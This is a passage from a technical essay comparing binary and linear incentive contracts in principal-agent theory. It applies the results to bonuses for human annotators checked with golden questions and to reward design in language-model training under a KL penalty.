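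The exponent can be a poor guide when n is moderate and ε is small. Lungu and Kontoyiannis consider fifty tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60 or 25 percent of the time. If the statistician tolerates a 1.6 percent chance of mistaking the 60 percent coin for the other, the chance of the reverse mistake is about 0.1 percent. If she tolerates only 0.006 percent, it is nearly 10 percent. Stein's rate puts it at about one in a million, whatever she tolerates. So a principal with fifty signals who insists on almost no false positives may have a much higher chance of a false negative than the theorem's rate suggests.

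### Mirrlees's rare and extreme fines

With a finite number of signals, the best pass mark can lie slightly below the idle agent's average. With twenty signals, lowering the mark from 0.1 to 0 raises the fine from 3.3 to 5.9 and cuts the gap from 0.001 to 0.0002. At a mark of −0.1, two-thirds of idle agents would pass, the fine would be 9.7, and the gap would be only 0.00004.

The wage floor limits how low the principal can set the pass mark, because it limits the fine. With 1,000 signals and a mark of −0.1, an idle agent would fail less than one time in a thousand, so it would take a fine of about 69 to deter him. For any given floor, the lowest mark that still deters therefore approaches the deviation's average score as the number of signals, n, grows.

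Without a floor, the principal can use the ruinous fines described earlier, which come from Mirrlees's *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (1999). Suppose that in the normal example she has a single signal and fines the agent 148, about nine times his normal wage, if the signal is below −5. This happens about once in a billion times if he works and about three times in ten million if he idles. The fine lowers his utility by 2.8 million units, while the effort of working lowers it by 0.8, so this small difference in risk is enough to deter him from idling. The gap is 0.14, compared with about 13 under linear pay.

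This contract punishes almost no deviations, unlike a lenient mark with rich data, which punishes almost all of them moderately. The contract is also much more sensitive to errors about the noise. Suppose a working agent scores below −5 once in ten million times, when the principal assumed once in a billion. The agent's expected loss is then 0.28 units of utility, and he would refuse the contract. If a working agent failed the lenient test once in a thousand times instead of the assumed 3 in 100,000, he would expect to lose about 0.001 units, and a slightly higher wage would make up for it.

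### When the principal cannot impose a fine

The case for leniency depends on the participation constraint. It fails under what Frick and colleagues call severe limited liability, where the wage floor is so high that the agent is at least as well off taking the easiest action at the lowest wage as quitting. In the normal example, a ban on wages below zero is enough to make limited liability severe, because idling takes no effort and a wage of zero is as good as the agent's outside option.

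An idle agent now loses nothing by failing and gains something whenever he passes by luck. To get him to work, the principal has to give him at least the same surplus on top of the cost of his effort. This surplus, which economists call an information rent, grows with the probability of a false positive, so the principal now pays for both errors. Jeong and colleagues similarly conclude that, without negative payments, their contract can leave the agent no better off than his outside option only if a low-effort agent never passes.

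The table gives the gap for several pass marks when there are twenty signals. The principal sets both wages as cheaply as she can, first with fines allowed and then with no wage below zero. The first-best wage is 16.1 in both cases.

| Pass mark | Working agent fails | Idle agent passes | Gap with fines | Gap without fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 33% | 0.001 | no such contract |
| 0.3 | 0.09% | 9% | 0.02 | 5.1 |
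| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 0.09% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

With a pass mark of 0.1, the high wage would have to be worth 1.19 units of utility to the agent, but no wage in this example is worth more than 1. At 0.5, the gap of 0.88 consists of about 0.53 in information rent and 0.35 in compensation for risk. The best mark is close to 0.52.

Theorem 2 gives the general result for two actions. Binary contracts still achieve the best possible rate, but with a symmetric mark, which makes both errors shrink equally fast. In terms of the likelihood-ratio test, the agent passes if the signals are more probable under the target action than under the deviation. The rate is the Chernoff distance between the two signal distributions:

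Ch(P, Q) = min over R of max{KL(R ‖ P), KL(R ‖ Q)}

The minimizing distribution R is equally far from P and Q in KL divergence. For normal distributions with means 0 and 1, R has a mean of 0.5 and the distance is 0.5²/2 = 1/8, down from ½ in the baseline model. Each additional signal removes about 12 percent of the gap instead of 39 percent, so when data are rich the principal needs roughly four times as many signals for the same precision. For the worker who passes 90 percent of his tests if careful and 50 percent if careless, the pass mark rises from just above half of the tests to about 73 percent, and the rate falls from 0.51 to 0.11.

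The floor doesn't always slow convergence, however. Frick and colleagues show that if the agent has several ways to slack, only the test against the one that takes the least effort needs a symmetric mark, because he would choose that one if he expected the lowest wage. The tests against the others can stay lenient. The overall rate is the smaller of the Chernoff distance for the least-effort deviation and the smallest KL divergence among the rest. If the worker can also slack in the subtler way described earlier, which takes more effort than carelessness but less than care, that deviation determines the rate with or without fines, because its divergence of 0.044 is less than 0.11.

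### A risk-neutral agent and the strictest mark

Now suppose the agent values every dollar equally and the wage floor is still high. Variable pay carries no surcharge for risk, so false negatives no longer matter in themselves, and the principal only wants to reduce the rent. Let p₁ be the chance of passing for an agent who takes the target action, p₀ the chance for one who deviates, and k the difference in their costs. The smallest bonus that deters the deviation is k/(p₁ − p₀), and the principal pays it with probability p₁. On average she pays

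k / (1 − p₀/p₁)

on top of the base wage. She therefore wants the ratio p₀/p₁ to be as low as possible, and it is lowest if she rewards only the result that favors the target action most strongly.

For the worker with twenty tests and k = 4 dollars, a bonus for at least twelve successes costs the employer $5.35 on average, of which $1.35 is rent. If the employer instead pays about $33 only for a perfect record, a careful worker earns it 12 percent of the time, and the rent is less than a hundredth of a cent. With 100 tests, a careful worker would have a perfect record about once in 38,000 attempts, and the bonus would be roughly $150,000.

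Frick and colleagues call this contract "minimally lenient". As the amount of data grows, even a diligent agent's chance of earning the bonus falls towards zero. With normal signals, no best contract exists, because raising the mark always lowers the ratio further. With more than two actions, the best contract is usually complicated and need not be binary. Without the high floor, there is no gap with a risk-neutral agent, so risk neutrality alone doesn't explain the strict mark.

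### Which monitoring is worth more

The choice of pass mark also affects which signals a principal should buy. For a given target action, Theorem 1 ranks monitoring systems by D, the divergence for the deviation that is hardest to detect. With enough data, the system with the larger D costs the principal less, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Even a binary contract with that system then costs less than the best contract of any form with the other.

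Take two inspection systems that report either good or bad. System A reports bad for 80 percent of idle agents and 1 percent of working ones. System B reports bad for 99 percent of idle agents and 20 percent of working ones. A bad report from A is strong evidence of idling, because it is 80 times as probable for an idle agent. From B it is only about five times as probable. B's strength is its good reports, which are 80 times as probable for a working agent. The divergences from idling to working are:

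System A: 0.8 ln(0.80/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.99) ≈ 3.2

System B: 0.99 ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.5

A converges about twice as fast. A lenient contract punishes only on strong evidence of a deviation, and precise bad news provides that evidence without putting agents who work at risk of punishment.

The ranking of A and B changes along with the best pass mark. Under severe limited liability the Chernoff distance applies, and it is the same in both directions. A and B are mirror images, so both have a distance of about 0.66 and they tie. With a risk-neutral agent and a high floor, the principal hands out rare prizes, and B is better because its good news is precise. Each further good report cuts the rent by a factor of about 80 under B and about 5 under A.

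Much of the literature uses a stricter standard of superiority, requiring it to hold with any amount of data and for every agent. The classic criterion is Blackwell's, under which one source of information is better than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. In 1995 Kim proposed a less demanding criterion for contracts, based on how widely the likelihood ratios spread. Frick and colleagues note that even this criterion, which Jewitt later developed, can't rank A and B when the principal has a single signal.

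In Xia's *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2026), the agent's action influences a true outcome, and the principal pays according to a noisy measure of it. For each measure, Xia takes every scheme with payments between 0 and 1 and lists the average payment it gives for each true outcome. Plotted as points, these lists form a shape called a zonotope. One measure costs the principal no more than another in every hidden-action problem exactly when its zonotope contains the other's. The result holds for agents with any attitude to risk, provided the action doesn't change that attitude. Chen independently derived the same criterion in 2025 for agents who can choose any distribution of outcomes at a cost.

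Xia also finds weaker criteria for two narrower questions. The criterion for comparing costs when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability allows all non-negative payments instead of capping them at 1. The criterion for which actions a principal can induce, regardless of cost, also allows negative payments. Both criteria rank some pairs of measures that the zonotope criterion leaves unranked, and the zonotope criterion ranks some pairs that Blackwell's doesn't.

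With only two true outcomes, however, the zonotope criterion is the same as Blackwell's. If the outcomes are working and idling, the zonotopes of A and B are different parallelograms with the same area, so neither contains the other. This is consistent with Frick and colleagues' ranking, because Xia requires a measure to be better for every target action, including targets that reverse which signals are good news, while Frick and colleagues fix the target and assume abundant data. A principal who knows which action she wants and has plenty of signals can use their ranking. If she has only a few signals, or must choose a measure before she knows what she will reward, A's larger divergence isn't enough reason to choose it.

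### How lenient are real bonuses?

There is little evidence on whether employers set lenient pass marks. Joseph and Kalwani (1998) surveyed firms about bonuses in *The Role of Bonus Pay in Salesforce Compensation Plans*. Frick and colleagues report that, when asked how selectively they paid bonuses, firms most often chose the least selective option, a bonus for 75 to 100 percent of workers. Frick and colleagues see this as a sign that firms tend to reward acceptable rather than exceptional performance, which may fit their theorem.

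The survey answers are evidence against very strict marks, at least among the firms that gave them, but they don't show whether a mark is lenient or symmetric. In the normal example with twenty signals, 98.7 percent of agents who work pass at a mark of 0.5, and more than 99.99 percent pass at a mark of 0.1, so both marks would fall into the same survey category. Telling them apart would require knowing how often a salesperson who slacked would still get the bonus, which firms can seldom observe.

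The survey also compared firms and salespeople at only one point in time, so it can't show whether firms became more lenient as they gathered more data, which would be a closer test of the theory. Nor can it show whether lenient bonuses cost firms less than strict ones. Firms may pay most of their staff a bonus for other reasons. Joseph and Kalwani studied bonuses as a way to reduce turnover and to steer effort towards goals such as selling new products.

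## When the agent can deviate by small amounts

If an agent has a finite list of actions, there is a smallest amount by which it can slack. A principal with enough signals can detect even that amount, and the exponential rate at which binary contracts approach the first-best depends on this. Many workers, however, can slack by any amount. Liu and colleagues prove that the ranking of the two contracts then reverses, with linear pay approaching the first-best at the best possible rate and binary pay much more slowly.

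Their agent, the annotator who compares pairs of chatbot responses, judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. He can choose any η from 0 to 1, and each further increase takes at least as much effort as the last. The company has no answer key, since two careful people may prefer different responses. Instead it slips n of the pairs into his workload twice and counts how often he gives the same answer both times. The chance of agreement on one pair is

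P(agree) = (1 + cη)/2

where c is close to 1 if a careful annotator nearly always repeats his choice. An annotator who guesses throughout agrees with himself half of the time. The company could also compare his answers with an expert's. The same formula applies, but c is usually smaller, because the two may have different tastes and many pairs are close calls.

Frick and colleagues measure the gap in wages alone. Here the gap is the shortfall in the company's payoff, the value of the annotations minus the wage. The rates are the same whether the company insists on the first-best quality or settles for a slightly different one.

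### Fisher information

The finite-action rate D is the KL divergence for the deviation that is hardest to detect. If deviations can be arbitrarily small, D is zero and says nothing about how good the monitoring is. Fisher information takes its place. It measures how quickly the distribution of a signal changes as effort changes:

I = E[(d/dη ln p(signal | η))²]

For a normal signal with mean η and standard deviation σ, I is 1/σ². For the annotator's repeated pairs, I is c²/(1 − c²η²). With c = 0.98, this is about 1.3 when he is careful half the time and 4.3 when he is careful 90 percent of the time. The value rises because a very careful annotator seldom contradicts himself, so each contradiction is stronger evidence.

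Independent signals add up, so n of them carry nI. The best estimate of η from n signals then has a standard error of about 1/√(nI). Fisher information is also related to the KL divergence. For a small deviation δ,

KL(deviation ‖ target) ≈ Iδ²/2

Halving the deviation therefore makes it four times as hard to detect.

### The new ranking

Liu and colleagues keep the risk-averse agent and the independent signals. They also assume that wages lie between a floor and a ceiling and that the first-best quality is strictly between 0 and 1. Their three theorems give the following results, each up to a constant factor:

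gap under the best binary contract: 1/√(I n log n)

gap under the best linear contract: 1/(I n)

gap under any contract: at least 1/(I n)

The gap under linear pay still shrinks like 1/n, as it did when the agent had a finite list of actions. But no contract can converge exponentially any more, and binary contracts have lost the most. To cut the gap to a tenth, a company with linear pay needs ten times as many signals, while a company with binary pay that starts from 1,000 signals needs about sixty times as many. Better signals also help linear pay more. If I quadruples, the linear gap falls to a quarter and the binary gap only to a half.

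The third result shows that linear contracts are optimal in rate. Liu and colleagues point out that these contracts may not be the best at any particular n, because another contract could have a smaller constant.

### Why the agent stops just above the pass mark

The signals are again normal with a standard deviation of 1, so I = 1, but their mean is now the effort level a, which the agent can set freely. Effort a lowers his utility by 5 + 5a². The principal wants a = 1, which lowers it by 10, while idling lowers it by 5. The agent's utility from pay is the square root of the wage, so the first-best wage is 100 and the gap equals the variance of his utility.

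Suppose the principal has 100 signals. If the agent could choose only between idling and a = 1, a lenient pass mark of 0.1 would work very well. The principal could offer 10 units of utility for a pass and 4.1 for a fail, and an agent who worked would almost never fail. But an agent who can choose any effort level would choose about 0.3 under this contract. He still passes 98 percent of the time and avoids more than nine-tenths of the cost of working at a = 1.

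The pass mark therefore has to be close to the target. Let m be the mark and B the difference in utility between the two wages. A little more effort raises the agent's expected utility from pay at the rate

B√n × φ(√n(a − m))

where φ is the standard normal density. Plotted against effort, this is a bell curve centered on the pass mark. Its peak grows like √n and its width shrinks like 1/√n. Outside that narrow band, more effort hardly changes his chance of passing.

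The agent raises his effort until the bell curve has fallen to his marginal cost. This cost doesn't depend on n, but the curve's peak rises with n, so he stops further out on the right-hand side as n grows. If he stops z standard errors above the mark, e^(−z²/2) has to be proportional to 1/√n, so z is roughly √(ln n) and he settles about √(ln n / n) above the mark. His chance of failing is close to φ(z)/z, which is of order 1/√(n ln n).

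Failures can't become much rarer than this, because an agent who almost never failed could ease off slightly without losing much of his chance at the bonus.

The principal can't make the bonus very small to reduce the variance of the agent's pay, because the agent would then stop working. With 10,000 signals and a pass mark exactly at the target, a bonus of only 0.25 units would make the agent's marginal gain equal his marginal cost. If he worked at the target level, he would fail half of the time, but the variance would be 0.016, not far above the 0.010 under linear pay. However, stopping work altogether would save him 5 units of effort and lose him, on average, only half of the 0.25-unit bonus. The bonus must cover everything he could save by not working, so it can't shrink as the number of signals grows, and the variance shrinks only as fast as the chance of failing.

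The table shows the cheapest contract with a pass mark that leads the agent to choose a = 1. In the linear contract, his utility from pay is ten times the average signal. (Strictly, this makes utility linear in the signal instead of the wage, but for small fluctuations the two are nearly the same.)

| Signals (n) | Effort above the pass mark | Agent fails | Binary gap | Linear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
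| 100 | 0.126 | 10% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 2.7% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.06% | 0.014 | 0.0001 |

The binary gap is about three times the linear gap at 100 signals and about 140 times at a million. At a million signals, both gaps are small relative to a wage of 100.

Linear pay avoids the problem because it rewards each unit of effort at the same rate. An agent loses as much pay per unit of effort withheld by easing off slightly as by idling.

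### Why no contract can beat 1/n

The third theorem rests on the Cramér–Rao inequality, which statisticians use to show how precise an estimate can be. In terms of utility, the argument is short. Let v be the agent's utility from pay, and let S be the derivative, with respect to effort, of the log-probability of all n signals. S has mean zero and variance nI. The rate at which more effort raises the agent's average utility from pay is the covariance of v and S. For the agent to stop exactly at the target, this rate must equal his marginal cost there. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

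marginal cost ≤ √(Var(v) × nI)

Var(v) ≥ (marginal cost)² / (nI)

In the example above, the marginal cost at the target is 10, so the variance is at least 100/n. The linear contract's variance is exactly 100/n.

Two neighboring effort levels produce almost the same signals. To make the agent prefer one to the other, the principal has to vary his pay with small differences in the evidence, most of which are due to luck. With continuous effort, the principal can no longer keep pay flat around the typical score to avoid paying for luck, because the agent could then work slightly less without losing pay.

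### How small is the smallest deviation?

The two theorems are consistent. Which one is more useful depends on how large the agent's smallest possible deviation is compared with the precision of the data.

For a rough calculation, suppose the smallest possible deviation is δ, so that the finite-action rate is about Iδ²/2, and set I and all other constants to one. The binary gap is then exp(−δ²n/2) and the linear gap is 1/n. With δ = 1, the binary gap is smaller from the first signal onwards. With δ = 0.1, the binary gap is exp(−0.005n), which is larger than 1/n for every n from 2 to about 1,460. With δ = 0.01, the principal would need about 250,000 signals before binary pay had the smaller gap.

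The crossing point depends on the constants. In the example with a cost of 5 + 5a², suppose the agent can choose effort only in steps of 0.1. At 100 signals, the best pass mark leaves a gap of 1.0 and linear pay leaves a gap of 0.9. Binary pay becomes cheaper at about 120 signals, well before 1,460. By 1,000 signals, its gap is below 0.001, compared with 0.09 for linear pay. With steps of 0.01, the crossing point moves to roughly 24,000 signals. In both calculations, binary pay needs around 200 times as much data when the steps are ten times finer.

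Frick and colleagues' theorem holds however small the smallest deviation is, but the principal needs more data as that deviation shrinks. With a continuum of actions, they expected convergence to be slower than exponential even under the best contract. They left the analysis of that case to future work because their statistical tools no longer applied.

Liu and colleagues make their own comparison by restricting the annotator to a grid of quality levels with spacing r. The best quality may fall between two grid points, which lowers the first-best by an amount of order r². A binary contract approaches this lower first-best exponentially, at a rate proportional to r², so a coarser grid speeds up convergence but lowers the first-best further. The total shortfall is smallest when r² is of order log n / n, and it is then of the same order. That would be far better than binary pay with continuous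 effort, and only slightly worse than linear pay.

A company usually can't impose such a grid, though, because it would have to stop the annotator from choosing a quality between two grid points, and it can't observe quality. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the grid as a benchmark and regard continuous quality as the more natural model of annotation. The finite model fits better where the work comes in large units, such as an inspection that a worker either carries out or skips.

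### What the simulations add

To check the rates, Liu and colleagues computed the gaps for an annotator with c = 0.98, a utility from pay of 1 − e^(−w) and an effort cost of 0.18η². The first-best quality is about 0.944. They calculated the linear gap for 30 values of n between 10 and 2,000. On logarithmic axes, the gap fell along a line with a slope of −0.997, compared with −1 in the theorem, and it settled at about 0.0123/n.

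The Cramér–Rao argument gives the same figure. The marginal cost at the first-best is 0.34 and I is 6.6, so the variance of utility is at least 0.0174/n, which translates into a gap of 0.0123/n. So in this example, when n is large, linear pay costs about as little as any contract can, matching the bound in its constant factor as well as its 1/n rate.

The binary gap followed the predicted 1/√(n log n) for n up to 2,000. When the researchers restricted the annotator to quality steps of 0.05, with n between 10 and 50, the gap fell exponentially instead. The curve for an intermediate grid lay between those for a coarse and a very fine grid, so the reversal sets in gradually as the available deviations get smaller.

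With 100 repeated pairs, both schemes cost the company only slightly more than the first-best wage, which is 0.175 in this example. Linear pay costs about 0.07 percent more. The best pass mark, which fails the annotator if he contradicts himself nine times or more, costs about 0.6 percent more. A company might reasonably accept the pass mark's extra cost for a bonus rule that annotators find easy to understand.

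A second set of calculations uses four collections of preference data to estimate how much a company would learn from an expert's checks. Linear pay closed the gap faster than binary pay under either kind of monitoring. On one of the collections, PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers also varied how often a careful annotator contradicts himself, and the ranking of the two contracts stayed the same. These calculations are less exact than the first set because they approximate effort in steps of 0.01 and let the annotator's best choice differ from the target by one step. Both sets represent the annotator with a formula, so the results confirm the mathematics for particular numbers but are not evidence about how people respond to either kind of pay.

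### When the agent can change course

An agent can also make small deviations by acting often and slacking only some of the time. Frick and colleagues extend their model to an agent who chooses T actions in a row. Each action accounts for 1/T of the total effort cost and produces n/T of the n signals. The agent sees the signals from his earlier actions before he chooses the next one. The principal pays him once, at the end.

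If T stays fixed while n grows, binary contracts still achieve the best possible rate, but that rate falls from D to D/T. A deviation at one stage affects only the signals from that stage, so the principal has only 1/T of the data to detect it. For the worker who passes 90 percent of his tests if careful and 50 percent if careless, each additional test removes about 40 percent of the gap if he decides once, but only about 10 percent if he decides five times.

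The contract that achieves this rate has a separate lenient test for every stage, and the agent must pass all of them to receive the high wage. A single lenient test on the overall average wouldn't be enough, because after four careful stages the agent could be careless in the fifth and still finish well above the passing mark. With separate tests, the rate is the same whether or not the agent can see his earlier results.

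The argument fails if the agent makes a new choice for every signal, so that T = n. The exponent Dn/T would then equal D however much data the principal collected. Frick and colleagues don't claim that the formula holds in this case. They note that a single deviation then has too small an effect for a statistical test to detect, and they leave both this case and continuous effort as open problems.

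Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky study a related question in papers from 2023 and 2024. They consider repeated games, in which the same players meet many times, and examine how monitoring affects the speed at which payoffs approach efficiency as the players become more patient. Their rates describe what happens as patience grows, whereas n here is the number of signals, so their results can't be read as rates in n.

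### Golden questions for annotators

The proof for binary contracts in Liu and colleagues' first paper relies on properties of the binomial distribution, which describes counts of agreements. A May 2025 follow-up by Liu, Cai and colleagues, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, shows that the slow rate holds more generally. A company mixes golden questions in with ordinary tasks to check an annotator's work. It uses his answers to n golden questions to compute a maximum-likelihood estimate of his effort, the effort level that would make those answers most probable. The company pays him a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

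The theorem covers a broad family of distributions that includes normal and yes-or-no signals. For every distribution in the family, the company can design a test that leads the annotator to choose the first-best effort and makes the variance of the pass-or-fail result at most of order 1/√(n log n). For at least one of these distributions, no test does better. The proof uses the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent signals is close to normal whichever of these distributions they come from, so the same bell curve of incentives appears around the pass mark.

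Liu, Cai and colleagues also mention that binary pay gives the company closer control over effort, an advantage that the rates don't capture. In the earlier example, suppose the principal has 10,000 signals and thinks the agent's cost of working is 5a² when it is 6a². Under the linear contract, the agent would reduce his effort from 1 to 0.83. Under a pass mark with a bonus of 7 units, he would reduce it by less than 0.001, because the marginal reward changes so quickly near the mark that a small change in effort makes it equal to his marginal cost again. (In both cases the base pay has to be high enough for him to accept the job.) A company that doesn't know its annotators' costs might therefore choose binary pay despite its slower rate.

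The follow-up also includes an experiment with real annotators. Its theory implies that golden questions should have clear answers and resemble the ordinary ones, since an annotator who can spot them could be careful only on those. To find questions with clear answers, the researchers selected pairs of responses for which a reward model predicted with very high confidence that one was better. They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them which of two responses was safer.

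Each participant judged nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Participants received a bonus of half the base payment only if they answered both golden questions correctly. For 45 participants, the golden questions looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and named the response to select. The researchers measured quality by accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

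| Golden questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labeled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, by about 4 percentage points, or less than a third of a question per person. Each group had 45 people, whom the researchers then split into those who passed and those who failed.

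The advantage, if it is real, concerns the choice of questions and not the form of pay. All 90 participants worked under the same kind of binary contract, with two golden questions (n = 2) and a pass mark that allowed no mistakes, whereas the researchers recommend using from a few tens of golden questions to a hundred. Because nobody received linear pay or worked without a bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful, or whether linear pay would have served the company better. To test the reversal, researchers would have to assign annotators to both kinds of pay and vary the number of golden questions.

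## How a trained model differs from a paid worker

The annotators in that experiment wanted money, knew the bonus rule and could have turned the job down. Developers use judgments like theirs to train a reward model, which then scores a language model's responses. Four premises must hold before a developer can treat this score as a wage and take the best form of reward from Frick and colleagues' theorem, or from Liu and colleagues' if the model can vary its effort continuously.

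1. The agent dislikes risk, so he values variable pay below its average.
2. Pay costs the principal something.
3. The agent can refuse the contract, so the principal has to make up for his effort and his risk.
4. The agent knows the contract and chooses his best response to it.

All four are at least roughly true of a factory worker or an annotator. For a model in training, the first three are false and the fourth is only approximately true. The situation changes again when a finished model reads about a reward in its prompt and decides what to do.

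### Training maximizes an average

The usual training objective is the expected reward minus any KL penalty. This objective is risk-neutral, meaning that a response that always scores 0.5 contributes as much to it as one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability.

With a risk-neutral agent, the gap disappears. Suppose the worker from the earlier examples values every dollar equally, and that careful work costs him the equivalent of $10 and careless work $6. His employer pays $1 plus $10 times the share of tests he passes. He earns $10 on average if he is careful and $6 if he is careless, so his pay just covers his effort either way, and raising the $10 slightly would make him prefer careful work. The average wage equals the first-best of $10 whether the employer runs one test or a hundred. His pay still fluctuates, but he doesn't need extra pay to accept that.

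Linear and pass-fail pay cost the same on average for any number of tests, unless a high wage floor rules such contracts out. With twenty tests, for example, a base wage of $4.65 plus a $5.35 bonus for at least twelve successes costs $10 on average, as linear pay does.

Some developers do build risk aversion into the objective. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build on methods that maximize the conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. They train a single model whose users can set the degree of risk aversion when they run it. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that risk-averse training earned a higher average reward on the least favorable prompts than ordinary training did. But this risk aversion is the developer's aversion to rare, harmful outputs.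 The loss in the theorems still doesn't arise, because nobody has to compensate the model for an uncertain score.

### A binary reward for responses is a linear one for the policy

Averaging has another consequence, which is easy to miss. Suppose a model answers carefully 70 percent of the time and carelessly the rest, and a grading program gives each response a 1 or a 0. Careful responses pass 90 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent. The average reward is

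0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

and for a model that answers carefully with probability p it is

0.5 + 0.4p

The expected reward rises in a straight line with p. Over 1,000 responses, the model collects about 780 points, give or take 13. Raising p by 0.01 adds four points on average, whether it starts at 0.70 or 0.98, so more care earns more however high p already is. The binary contract on each response is therefore a linear contract on the policy.

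Under a binary contract on the policy, the developer might instead give a single reward of 1 if at least 850 of the 1,000 responses passed, and 0 otherwise. A policy with p = 0.70 would almost never earn the reward, since 850 is more than five standard deviations above its average. A policy with p = 0.95 would almost always earn it. Companies apply rules of this kind when they release a model only if it reaches a set score on a benchmark, but they don't usually reward a model this way during training.

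The two theorems would therefore refer to different values of n. If the action is a single response, the list of possible actions is large but finite, and n is the number of tests on that response, say fifty. This case matches Frick and colleagues' model more closely. If the action is the policy, p can take any value from 0 to 1, and n is the number of graded responses from that policy. This case closely matches Liu and colleagues' model, in which an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η. Their result favors linear pay, which a pass-or-fail score on every response already provides at the level of the policy. So a developer who took the theorem about continuous effort as advice to replace pass-or-fail scores with partial credit would be applying it to single responses instead of the policy.

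Even when counted per policy, n is smaller than the run's total number of signals, because every update changes the policy. In Li and colleagues' coding experiments, at most 1,024 graded programs came from any one policy, although the whole run produced 786,432. If the run is instead treated as a single long job in which every response is a new choice, the number of choices T grows in proportion to the number of signals. With fifty tests per response, n = 50T, so the exponent Dn/T in Frick and colleagues' extension stays at 50D however long training lasts.

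### What could the gap measure?

For an employer, the gap consists of extra wages. A training reward is only a number in a program, and a reward of 1 costs the developer no more than a reward of 0. For the comparison with wages to be meaningful, the gap has to measure some other loss, which could be the bad behavior that remains after training or unwanted drift from the reference model.

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate both. If training fully maximizes the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), the resulting policy is

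π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp[r(y)/β] / Z

where y is a response, r(y) is its average reward over the scoring noise, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β, meaning a weak penalty, makes the factor more extreme.

With only two kinds of response, the formula is easy to derive. Let p₀ be the probability of a careful response under the reference model, and let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards for careful and careless responses. The objective is

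p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀ − β [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × exp[(r₁ − r₀)/β]

Only the difference between the average rewards for careful and careless responses matters. Suppose the reference model answers carefully 70 percent of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3, and β is 0.25. A perfect grader gives 1 to careful responses and 0 to careless ones. Training then multiplies the odds by e⁴ ≈ 55, to about 127 to 1, and only 0.8 percent of responses remain careless.

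The table compares this with imperfect grading. The grader runs twenty tests on each response. A careful response passes each test with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.5.

| Reward | Average if careful | Average if careless | Difference | Careless responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Binary, at least 12 tests | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.1% |
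| Binary, at least 15 tests | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.9% |
| Binary, all 20 tests | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 8.0% |

At first sight, the result supports binary rewards. A pass mark of 15 comes close to the perfect grader, while the pass rate leaves about ten times as many careless responses. The best mark is no longer lenient, though. The difference between the two averages is 1 − f − q, where f is the rate of false negatives and q the rate of false positives, so both errors do the same damage. (Requiring all twenty successes does badly here because even careful responses fail a tenth of the tests. It would lose nothing with software tests that a correct patch always passes.)

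But the developer can multiply the pass rate by 2.5. The difference between the averages is then 1, and the share of careless responses falls to 0.8 percent, the same as with the perfect grader. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 has the same effect. It would even work with a single test, because the noise averages out. An employer who made her bonuses two and a half times as large would have to pay for them, or at least for the added risk, but the developer pays nothing. The table therefore ranks the rewards by how far apart they place the two kinds of response, which the developer can change at will. (Stronger rewards also amplify any scoring errors that repeat whenever the same response comes up.)

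The schemes also don't differ in drift in this example. Two rewards that produce the same share of careful responses produce the same policy, and so the same divergence from the reference model. That divergence is about 0.32 when the share rises from 70 to 99.2 percent.

With more kinds of response, binary and graded rewards can cause different amounts of drift from the reference model. Suppose half of the reference model's careful responses are brief and half are long, and the developer has no preference between them. A binary reward that both kinds always earn keeps them equally common. A graded reward that gives 0.9 to the brief ones and 1 to the long ones, with β = 0.1, makes the long ones e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as common as the brief ones. This change in the mix adds drift without increasing the share of careful responses. Of all policies with a given share of careful responses, the one closest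 to the reference model keeps the original mix.

This is a reason to use coarse rewards, but only if the developer has no preference between the long and brief responses. If the long responses are better because they handle cases the brief ones miss, a shift toward them is an improvement that the binary reward can't produce. Neither the argument nor this objection depends on how fast a gap shrinks with n.

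### Training without an outside option

In the wage model, the participation constraint sets the level of pay and makes false negatives costlier than false positives when data are rich.

In training, the overall level of the rewards makes no difference. In the earlier batch of sixteen programs, rewards of 101 and 100 would give the same pushes as rewards of 1 and 0, because the yardstick would also rise by 100. In the formula for the policy, adding a constant to every reward multiplies every probability by the same number, which Z cancels. A model can write that it declines to help, but that refusal is another response with its own score, and it doesn't end the training or oblige the developer to offer more.

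For this reason, even a risk-averse objective wouldn't restore the gap. In the wage model, risk aversion costs the employer money only because the agent can walk away. The closest economic case is severe limited liability, but there the employer still pays the worker a surplus in money, which a developer doesn't.

### Learning instead of choosing

The agent in the wage model picks his best response to the contract, but a model in training doesn't have to represent the contract, because an algorithm makes its high-scoring responses a little more likely. The formula for the policy describes the end of this process, which training may not reach. For example, training can't raise the probability of a response that never appears in the samples.

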